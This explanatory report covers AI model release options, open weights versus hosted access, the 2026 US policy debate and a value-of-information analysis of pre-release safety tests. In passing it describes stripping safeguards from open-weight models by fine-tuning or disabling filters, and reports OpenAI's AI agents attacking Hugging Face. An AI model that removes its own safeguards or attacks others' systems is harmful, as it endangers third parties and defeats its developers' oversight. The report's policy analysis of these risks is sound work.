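# Technical research for decisions on the openness of AI models and access to them

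## Ways of releasing an AI model, and the terms used to judge them

After training an AI model, a developer has to decide who may use it and in what form. The developer can keep the model inside the company, offer it to the public through a website, post its files for anyone to download, or choose one of several options in between. The choice matters to governments as well as companies because a model that helps a security team find flaws in its own software may help a criminal find them first. People who disagree about the right choice often disagree about facts that researchers can try to measure, such as how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do, or how long its protections last once its files are public.

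### What model weights are

A language model turns one text into another by a very long calculation, and the weights (or parameters) are the numbers in that calculation. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model in 2026 that has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the technical summary in its *Kimi K3*. The code that runs the calculation is short by comparison and mostly standard, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

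Most people use AI models without ever handling the weights. They type into a chat window, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program calls another), and the model runs on someone else's computers. A hosted model is one that users can reach only in this way, through a service that its developer or a partner controls. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper and says that some companies control your dealings with the helper while others let you take it home.

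Someone who downloads a model's weights can do things that the user of a hosted service cannot. A hospital can run the model on patient records that must not leave the building. A researcher can examine the model's internal activity as it runs, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count among the main scientific benefits of open weights. Anyone with the hardware can keep the same version for years, whereas the company behind a hosted model may replace it without notice. They can also train the model further on examples of their own choosing and give the altered copy to others, without any outsider knowing.

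### From internal use to full publication

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. Public argument tends to set only "open" against "closed". The more open the release, the more easily outsiders can study the system and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks. The version below also lists vetted access and fine-tuning services separately, since developers now use both.

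| Form of release | What the developer can monitor | What it can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | In principle, all use | Everything |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | Requests, and who is making them for what stated purpose | Any user's access, the safeguards, the model |
| Public service | Requests and accounts, often with little knowledge of the person behind them | Any account, the safeguards, the model |
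| Fine-tuning service | Requests, plus the training examples that customers submit | The above, plus any customised version |
| Downloadable weights | Downloads from its own page and whatever users make public | Its own download page and future versions, but no existing copy |
| Full publication of weights, data and code | The same | The same, and others also hold the means of rebuilding the model |

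When a developer keeps a model for internal use, the public may not know it exists. The public knew about Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, but at the time of Solaiman's paper only their developers could study them. Outsiders depended on samples that the companies chose to publish. Solaiman mentions releases that showed only animals or human silhouettes, so outsiders could not judge how the systems depicted people.

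Vetted access means that the developer checks a user's identity and purpose before giving access to sensitive capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer can also send the weights to vetted users, but this is a much weaker safeguard. Solaiman considers it unreliable as a technical control because an approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague, though it still makes access somewhat harder.

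A developer that offers a model as a public service gives up most checks on who can use it but keeps control over the service. It can limit how many requests an account makes, look for patterns of abuse and close the account. Anthropic has banned accounts for misusing its Claude models, CBS News reports. The developer can also withdraw a bad model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found its April 2025 update excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. However, the developer cannot see what people do with the model's answers.

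Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit a model to a particular job. In a fine-tuning service the customer supplies the examples and the developer trains and hosts the altered model, so the weights never leave its computers. The customer gains real power over the model's behaviour all the same. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, note that fine-tuning can override a hosted model's safety training even when the customer intends no harm. The developer can inspect the examples and refuse the job, although spotting harmful examples that someone has disguised remains an unsolved technical problem. A developer that plans to publish its weights later might use the service as a rehearsal, and Casper and colleagues point out that it would then want to leave the training data mostly unrestricted, so as to see what people will try. (Engineers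 are also exploring split deployment, which keeps part of a model on the developer's servers, and encrypted models.)

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, its developer no longer controls how it is used. Full publication also includes the training data and code, so others can examine what went into the model and, with enough computing power, rebuild it. The best-known early cases came from groups not focused on profit. The EleutherAI collective released its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models with their dataset, the Pile, and more than 1,000 researchers in the BigScience project built the multilingual model BLOOM in the open.

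Staged release is one of Solaiman's levels, but it is a way of moving through the others, with testing or monitoring between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version before the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, which shows that a staged plan depends on keeping the files secure.

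A more recent case combines staging with vetting. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time it gave selected security partners access in tiers, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes the most sensitive features as open only to vetted partners. Z.ai published the weights once it judged its evaluations complete, according to Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff. Publication ended whatever protection the vetting had given, because anyone able to run the model could then use it without being vetted.

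### Open weights and open source

The press and many developers call downloadable models "open source", usually inaccurately. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which anyone can rebuild and change the program. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and a good account of the training data, and most published models come with neither. Tse and colleagues therefore prefer to call these models "open-weight". They also note that openness has no single agreed definition. The Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation each have a scheme, and both look at which components a developer has released and under what licence.

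Kimi K3 meets neither requirement. NVIDIA, which lists the model on its platform, marks the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. Moonshot AI's licence lets people use, alter and sell the model, but sets conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt. CBS News uses "open source" loosely when it lists Kimi among models that are both open-weight and open source. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, a standard software licence with no such conditions for large businesses.

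These distinctions matter a great deal to a company planning a product and to a scientist who wants to reproduce a result. They matter less for preventing misuse, because a criminal who has the weights can ignore the licence.

### Why access depends on more than release

A developer can publish a model that hardly anyone can run. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people can use it in practice). They sort the factors that determine access into three groups. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to store, run and adapt a model. Technical usability covers interfaces, the skill a user needs, speed, and restrictions by age or region. Utility is whether the model is useful to a particular user, which depends partly on the languages it handles, how much text it can take in and how recent its training data are.

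Resourcing is the easiest to quantify, since the memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. Solaiman and colleagues estimate the memory and chips needed for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes. Their estimate uses NVIDIA's H100 chip, which holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes 11 chips, and working with the longest texts it accepts takes 12. At about $25,000 each, 12 chips cost $300,000, not including servers. Storing each weight less precisely, in one byte, reduces the minimum to eight chips and $200,000.

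Kimi K3 is about seven times as large. Moonshot stores most of its weights in about half a byte each and the rest more precisely, and the published files still total about 1.56 terabytes. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights for any given piece of text, which reduces computation, but the rest have to stay in memory because the next piece may need them. AMD describes running Kimi K3 on a server with eight of its chips, each with 288 gibibytes of memory. Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips to serve the model efficiently to many users.

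No ordinary home computer comes close to this, but a company can rent the machines by the hour, and an individual can use the model through any firm that hosts it. Many users of a very large open-weight model will use it through a host, which chooses what to log and filter. Tse and colleagues infer that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They add, correctly, that one capable team could strip out a model's safeguards and republish it for everybody else, though those users would still need the hardware or a willing host. Some smaller models can run on a personal computer, such as an 8-billion-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that Solaiman and colleagues mention.

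A less open release can have greater usability. A free chat page for a hosted model may give unskilled users more capability than a terabyte of files that take an engineer to set up. Models also differ in utility. The documentation for Llama 3.1 lists eight languages, while that for DeepSeek v3 lists dozens, including Burmese and Zulu, so their usefulness to a Burmese speaker is very different, whether the purpose is legitimate or harmful.

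### What sets open weights apart

Three properties distinguish an open-weight release from every hosted arrangement, however generous.

**Anyone who has the weights can switch off external safeguards.** Developers of hosted models commonly add filters that block harmful requests and answers. A developer can publish such a filter alongside its weights, and honest businesses may find it useful. But Casper and colleagues say that anyone running the model can trivially disable the filter, since it is a separate program on their own machine.

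**Someone who has a model's weights can modify the model itself.** Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to alter what it will do. Users of a hosted model can sometimes word a request so that the model answers what it should have refused, but people who have the weights can also use more powerful methods. The same access lets a clinic adapt a model to its own specialism, and developers have not yet found a way to allow such adaptations without also allowing harmful ones. A model's tamper resistance is the amount of effort, data and computing needed to make a harmful change, and researchers can test it.

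A developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can remove a model's page, which makes the model harder to find, but existing copies still work. A corrected version protects only the people who choose to install it. Because a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot undo their publication, a mistaken release is worse than a mistaken delay of the same length if the model turns out to be dangerous.

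### Terms for judging a release

**Uplift** is the difference between what a person can achieve with a model and what they can achieve with a stated alternative. If a novice using a search engine finds two of the ten flaws in a test program, but finds five using a new model, the uplift is three flaws.

**Baseline** means the tools, models and information that the new model is compared with. In the example, it is the search engine. If the novice could instead have found four flaws with an older open-weight model, the uplift from the new one would shrink to a single flaw, so an uplift figure means very little unless its baseline is stated.

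**Marginal risk** is the risk that a release adds beyond what would exist without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term this way, and Sayash Kapoor and colleagues have built a framework for assessing it. If fraudsters can already download a model that writes convincing scam emails, publishing an equally good one adds little risk. Uplift concerns what one person can do, whereas marginal risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well their targets can defend themselves.

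A **safeguard** is any measure meant to stop a model from being used for harm. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse requests for ransomware. Others operate outside it, such as a filter that catches those requests or a rule that closes the user's account. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the others still work if one fails. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses direct control of most of these safeguards.

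**Elicitation** is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails to find a flaw when asked once may succeed when given programming tools and twenty attempts, so a tester who asks only once may wrongly conclude that it can't. Open-weight models need more elicitation because people may end up using a modified version. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers measure what a well-resourced outsider could get from the model after fine-tuning it.

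## Three views on releasing capable models

In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Shepard and Eastland describe the reaction in Washington in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. A White House official said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The Treasury Secretary raised the prospect of sanctions, and technology companies began to worry about a ban on open-weight models.

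The companies answered with letters and essays on questions researchers had debated since at least 2023. Some people favour openness by default, which would let a developer publish a model's weights unless someone shows that publication adds harm. Others want mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, whether open-weight or hosted. Still others want access to widen in tiers, with some weights withheld at least for a time. Many people hold parts of more than one of these views.

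### Openness by default

The main recent statement of this position is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers dated 24 July. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 signatories on the first day and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies by 2 August, still without Anthropic. The later list includes Amazon, SpaceX, the Linux Foundation, and security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

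The signatories argue from five premises:

1. Competition spreads the gains from AI. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on a published model without training their own or paying top prices for every task, and the rivalry extends to chips, cloud services and applications.
2. Customers need control over technology they depend on. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data, adapts the model to its work and avoids dependence on a single supplier.
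3. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks.
4. Outside scrutiny makes models safer. Researchers who can examine a model can find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as programmers have done with open-source software.
5. Hosted models are not safe by default. Attackers can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If society relies on a handful of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

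They conclude that policymakers should avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction.

The signatories also admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that a prohibition is the wrong remedy because defenders need capable models too. The weakest point in their case is that they do not explain what would count as a demonstrated harm, or what anyone could do about a dangerous model if the harm were demonstrated only after publication.

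An incident that same month supports their point about defenders. OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models. Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model in its defence because hosted models restrict cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). The incident is good evidence that defenders can need capable models at short notice, but weaker evidence that everyone should have them, since a hosted model with vetted access for security teams might have served Hugging Face just as well.

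The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, bases its argument less on security. It considers restriction the greater danger at present, because a government that favours one kind of model could hold back American developers and interfere with people's access to information. It accepts that AI raises real cybersecurity concerns but wants policymakers to treat them as concerns about AI in general.

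Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more ambitious political argument on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He claims that people have never found a single objective answer to what makes a good life, so he thinks no single superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) could serve everyone's values. He argues that if a few companies or governments control the most powerful systems, the results will favour them over everyone else. According to the summary in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026), he therefore wants to distribute the technology widely so that individuals, businesses, governments and rival AI systems can check one another.

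Zuckerberg concedes that AI could aid cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse and government surveillance, and that autonomous systems might escape human control. But he thinks the alternative is worse, and finds it "inherently problematic" to think that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", in a passage quoted in Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. The benefits in the July letter are mostly economic and practical, so a better hosted service might supply some of them. But his argument here is about concentrated power, and a hosted service cannot remove its own provider's power to change the terms or shut off access.

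### Safety testing for every capable model

Anthropic published its position on 27 July in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some people had accused the company of wanting to outlaw its competition. Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Amodei starts from the claim that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, which anyone can use for the cost of the computing. More capable models might help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack, or might have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Publishing the weights of such a model could increase these risks, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply afterwards. But testers can investigate whether a given model poses that extra risk and whether its developer can reduce it. Amodei concludes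 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Amodei thinks banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models would not address the threat of attacks, since the people planning them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is more worried that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that openness is irrelevant to that danger because the worst such model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He would address the danger by restricting sales of advanced chips and stopping industrial-scale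 distillation. Amodei and Zuckerberg both worry about concentrated power, but they differ on whose power concerns them. Publishing weights might weaken a dominant company, but it would do little about a secret military model.

Amodei agrees with the signatories of the July letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But he rejects their claims about safety. He thinks it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop, and that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. He gives the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon, whereas defending a population takes years even when it goes well, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. He presents this as a worry that should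 be tested.

Tests before release can show what a model enables a person to do, but they alone cannot establish whether attackers or defenders gain more. That also depends on conditions outside the laboratory, such as how quickly hospitals detect an outbreak or companies fix their software.

Amodei also does not name a pass mark for the rule, or say what should happen to a model that fails. The rule would probably affect hosted and open-weight models differently. Testers could fairly give a hosted model credit for its filters and account monitoring, but they would have to judge an open-weight model largely without such protections. Applying the same rule to both could therefore end up stopping mostly open releases. Amodei hopes that new ways of training will narrow this gap, and mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on building models from separable modules. He adds that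 testing would have to be global to work, including in China, and thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's demand that tests should decide the question.

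### Access in tiers

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out an early version of this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought that open publication had so far done much more good than harm, and they did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish. They worried that models likely to arrive soon, which would match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks, could cause extreme harms, such as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society.

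"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" argues that developers should not publish certain highly capable models, "at least not initially". According to the paper, such models could help malicious people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Publishing the weights would reduce some risks but could make these extreme ones worse overall. The paper also argues that developers can achieve many of the aims of openness in less risky ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access.

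The claim that publication makes extreme risks worse is the most contentious of these, and it runs directly against the open-source precedent in the July letter. Seger and colleagues base it on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who identified five factors that decide whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more:

- whether either side would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
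- how well each side can understand and apply it;
- how many more people will work on defences as a result;
- whether effective fixes exist;
- how hard it is to get those fixes to everyone who needs them.

Ordinary software does well on this list. Attackers would probably find its flaws anyway, a patch usually fixes the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. AI models do worse, because engineers often cannot tell which part of a model causes a harmful behaviour, and their corrections tend to be partial. Users also have less reason to install these corrections. A software patch protects the person who installs it, while a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability will keep the old version. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, because the balance will vary with the model and its uses, and defences may improve.

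The word "initially" is important here. A model that is too risky to publish this year may become safe to publish once people have better defences against it, so a delay can be useful even if it ends in full publication. (Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a short version of this.)

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) developed the idea into a system of tiers. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, its developer could restrict downloads to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank does with its health data. Other users could run the model in a sandbox without obtaining its weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Governments would also strengthen their defences against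 misuse that the restrictions did not prevent. Some models might not qualify for any tier, and *Beyond the Binary* states that "if a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all."

The system works only if every developer with a comparable model follows it, because one company's caution achieves little if another can publish a similar model with few checks. For example, in 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an update to its R1 model that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed tests for weapons risk, so the comparison does not show that R1 was as dangerous.

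Solaiman's doubts about sending weights to approved users apply here too. Seger and colleagues note that Meta initially gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and the weights leaked about a week later. For a model whose release really would be dangerous, a sandbox is much safer than sending weights to approved users.

Seger and colleagues also answered the argument from concentrated power. They point out that "democratising AI" can mean spreading the ability to develop it, use it, profit from it or govern it. Open weights help most with development, since outsiders can adapt and improve a model. But few outsiders can afford to train a leading model from scratch, and the original developer can absorb their best ideas into its own products. Open weights help least with governance, because a company that publishes its weights has still made that decision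 without asking the public. Seger and colleagues therefore propose citizens' assemblies, publicly chosen oversight boards and ordinary regulation to share the power more directly. These proposals respond well to Zuckerberg's worry about who makes the decisions. They do much less for a business that fears losing access to a hosted model, because a public board could still approve a restriction that harms it.

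### Commercial interests

Most participants in this argument would benefit if their side won. NVIDIA sells the chips that run AI models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that wider use of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Meta, which earns its money from advertising, can give weights away at little cost and undercut rivals that charge for access. Microsoft's chief executive has argued that open-weight models will help customers control their costs. Google and OpenAI sell access mostly to hosted models, but they signed the letter too. Anthropic also sells hosted access, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, though he says this has never been his goal. David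 Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, and others accuse Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, Axios reports. The researchers behind the tiered proposals work mainly at universities and policy institutes, which would have more work to do under the standards and evaluations these researchers recommend.

None of this makes any of the arguments wrong. It does make independent measurements more valuable than a company's own assurances.

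### Where the views agree

The positions are closer than the public dispute suggests. None of the main statements calls for a ban on open-weight models as a class. Huang wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", and Özcan and colleagues expect open access to remain appropriate for most systems. Everyone accepts that published weights cannot be recalled. Nobody claims that hosting alone makes a model safe. Amodei wants hosted models tested as well, and Seger and colleagues accept that people can misuse a hosted model if its restrictions are ineffective.

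The signatories defend distillation as a normal technique, while Amodei wants a crackdown on large-scale operations, but both prefer targeted legal and commercial measures to a general ban on open weights.

Meta's conduct is closer to the other two positions than a reader of Zuckerberg's essay might expect. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that the company declined to release the weights of its Muse Spark model earlier in 2026, citing safety concerns, and promised in August to open a version of it. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports him saying that Meta's independent board could approve safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. A company that follows such a procedure has accepted that some checks should come before publication, although it still chooses the rules.

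Some of the movement has been in the other direction. Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper, now works at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change. In an October 2026 article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), she said the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. She may not have changed her mind about the most dangerous models, since the 2023 paper already counted wider control among the benefits of openness.

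### Where the views part

One remaining disagreement is about who carries the burden of proof, which experiments cannot settle. Suppose testers cannot tell whether a new model would help a terrorist. The signatories' principle favours publication, because nobody has demonstrated any harm. Özcan and colleagues would withhold the weights until there is credible evidence that the developer can manage the risks. Amodei does not say what he would do after an inconclusive test. To make such cases rarer, researchers would need better evidence on four factual claims.

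The first is about added harm. Supporters of openness tend to see a new open-weight model as one more among many that people can already use, while supporters of tiers expect some coming models to give malicious people abilities they would otherwise lack. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe this test in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* and object that its standard keeps shifting. If each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, ten developers in a row could each truthfully report a small increase in danger, and the total could still be large.

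People also disagree about how long safeguards last after a model is published. The signatories expect a broad community of researchers to strengthen them over time. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no reliable method existed to stop people from getting around them. Özcan and colleagues report thousands of altered models on Hugging Face with their protections deliberately removed, but still think it is far too early to give up on tamper-resistant designs. If a safeguard could withstand months of effort by a skilled team, both Amodei and the supporters of tiers would have much less reason to treat open weights differently.

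Each side argues about the balance between attack and defence using a field that favours its view. The signatories discuss cybersecurity, where a company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it, while Amodei discusses pandemics, where a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to millions of people. Both could be right about their own examples, in which case a single rule for all dangerous capabilities would be a mistake.

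Finally, people in this debate agree that open weights are useful but disagree about how much of that usefulness would remain under limited access. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models are scarce, so neither side can reliably estimate the economic losses from a restriction. The losses would also fall unevenly. A university laboratory with a good reputation might get nearly everything it needs from a verified download, while a small company in a country with no approved institutions could get nothing.

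## Which technical answers would change a release decision

The factual disputes behind the three views contain hundreds of smaller questions, too many for researchers to study. Some are interesting, but their answers would not affect who gets access to a model. A question is useful for release decisions if at least one plausible answer would lead a developer or a government to act differently.

Suppose a government will let a company publish a model unless testers find that it helps people make a dangerous virus. A careful study of whether the model writes slightly better scam emails would not change that decision, whatever it found. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example. The American executive order on AI then in force required companies to share certain results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) with the government,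 but it did not spell out whether or how those results would affect any particular decision.

### The value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with a piece of evidence than without it. If no possible result would change their choice, the value is zero.

Here is a case with invented numbers. A developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing is worth +10 if the model is safe and −90 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Withholding the weights is worth 0. If the developer publishes without testing, it can expect

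0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = 8 − 18 = −10.

Without a test, the developer should withhold the weights, for a payoff of 0. With a perfect test, it could publish in the 80% of cases where the model is safe and withhold in the rest, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The perfect test is therefore worth 8.

Real tests make mistakes in both directions. Suppose one clears 90% of safe models and catches 80% of dangerous ones, and the developer publishes only when the test clears the model. There is a 72% chance that the model is safe and cleared (0.8 × 0.9), and a 4% chance that it is dangerous and the test misses it (0.2 × 0.2). The developer can expect

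0.72 × 10 − 0.04 × 90 = 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6.

If the test catches only 60% of dangerous models, the chance of a miss doubles to 8%, and the sum becomes 7.2 − 7.2 = 0. The test is then useless, even though it is right 84% of the time. The better test is useful, but it is right only slightly more often, 88% of the time.

Publishing a model breaks even when the chance that it is dangerous is 10%, because the expected benefit (0.9 × 10) then equals the expected harm (0.1 × 90). If the better test clears a model, that chance falls from 20% to about 5%, so the developer should publish. If the worse test clears it, the chance falls only to 10%, so publishing is no better than withholding.

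The value of these tests depends heavily on the developer's initial estimate of the danger. Both imperfect tests in this table clear 90% of safe models.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test | Value of a test that catches 80% | Value of a test that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Publish (+9) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Publish (+5) | 4.5 | 2.65 | 1.75 |
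| 10% | Either (0) | 9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 20% | Withhold (0) | 8 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 40% | Withhold (0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Tests are most useful when the decision is close. If the chance of danger is 1% before testing, even a bad result from the 80% test would raise it only to about 7.5%, so the developer would publish anyway. If the chance is 40%, a good result would not lower it enough for the developer to publish.

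The case also suggests that when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit, researchers should work hardest on not missing dangerous models. At a 20% chance of danger, catching 90% of dangerous models instead of 80% adds 1.8 to the test's value, while clearing all the safe models instead of 90% adds only 0.8. In practice, catching more dangerous models requires better elicitation and testing models after tampering.

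### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of −90 is a judgement about how bad the harm would be, and people disagree about it. Someone who puts the harm at −20 would publish the untested model, expecting +4, and would find the 60% test worth 1.6. Two people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a test is worth running. Bateman and colleagues treat tolerance of risk as a value judgement, and ask only that decision-makers reason well, apply their standards consistently and explain them. A company may also use different numbers from a government, because the company collects much of the benefit while other people suffer most of the harm.

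The calculation also leaves out what other developers publish. Suppose a rival is certain to release an equivalent model, which will bring half of the benefit and 80 of the 90 points of harm anyway. Publishing then adds either +5 or −10 points. The developer can expect +2 without any test, and even a perfect test would raise that by only 2 points. Release decisions therefore depend heavily on the baseline and the capability lag (the time open-weight models take to match a hosted one).

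The calculation also leaves out the option to publish later. If a six-month delay reduced the benefit from 10 to 8 but gave defenders time to reduce the harm from 90 to 20, the expected value of publishing the untested model after the delay would be 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 20 = +2.4. In that case, research on how fast defenders can fix their systems would change the decision, even if nobody could tell whether the model was dangerous.

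Finally, nobody knows the error rates of real safety tests with much confidence, because testers have few known dangerous models to practise on. Waiting for better tests also has a drawback. Bateman and colleagues warn that people who benefit from delay can exploit the limits of evaluations, as happened with the regulation of tobacco and greenhouse gases.

### The decisions and the facts behind them

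Developers and governments have five main decisions to make about access to a capable model, and technical findings could change each one.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | A finding that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | The developer | A person who modifies the model gains little over what they can already download |
| Delay publication | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Defenders can fix most of the relevant weaknesses during the delay |
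| Require tests before release | A government | The available tests miss too many dangerous models to be worth their cost |
| Restrict use or hosting | A government, a cloud company or a download site | Most harmful use would move to places that the restriction cannot reach |
| Vet users | The developer, or a government through licences | The checks turn away many legitimate users and few dangerous ones |

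Whether a developer can verify its users' nationality can affect who gets access to a model. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A reliable way to check nationality might have let it keep serving Americans.

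How well restrictions on hosting work depends on where people run their models. The journalist Tony Peng has argued that an American ban on an open-weight model would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because people share published weights around the world within minutes. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that users need a site such as Hugging Face to download the weights or a cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. MacCarthy is more likely to be right about a model as large as Kimi K3 than about one that runs on a laptop. Researchers could measure how much of each model's use passes through hosts within a government's reach, so that the government knows which models a ban could affect.

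### Policy in the United States

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments on models with widely available weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, argued that the benefits were probably substantial and warned against broad regulation based on "speculative risks" (CDT, 2024). Its case rested on marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add beyond that of closed models and existing technologies such as the internet. In its July report, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against thresholds, and then act if necessary.

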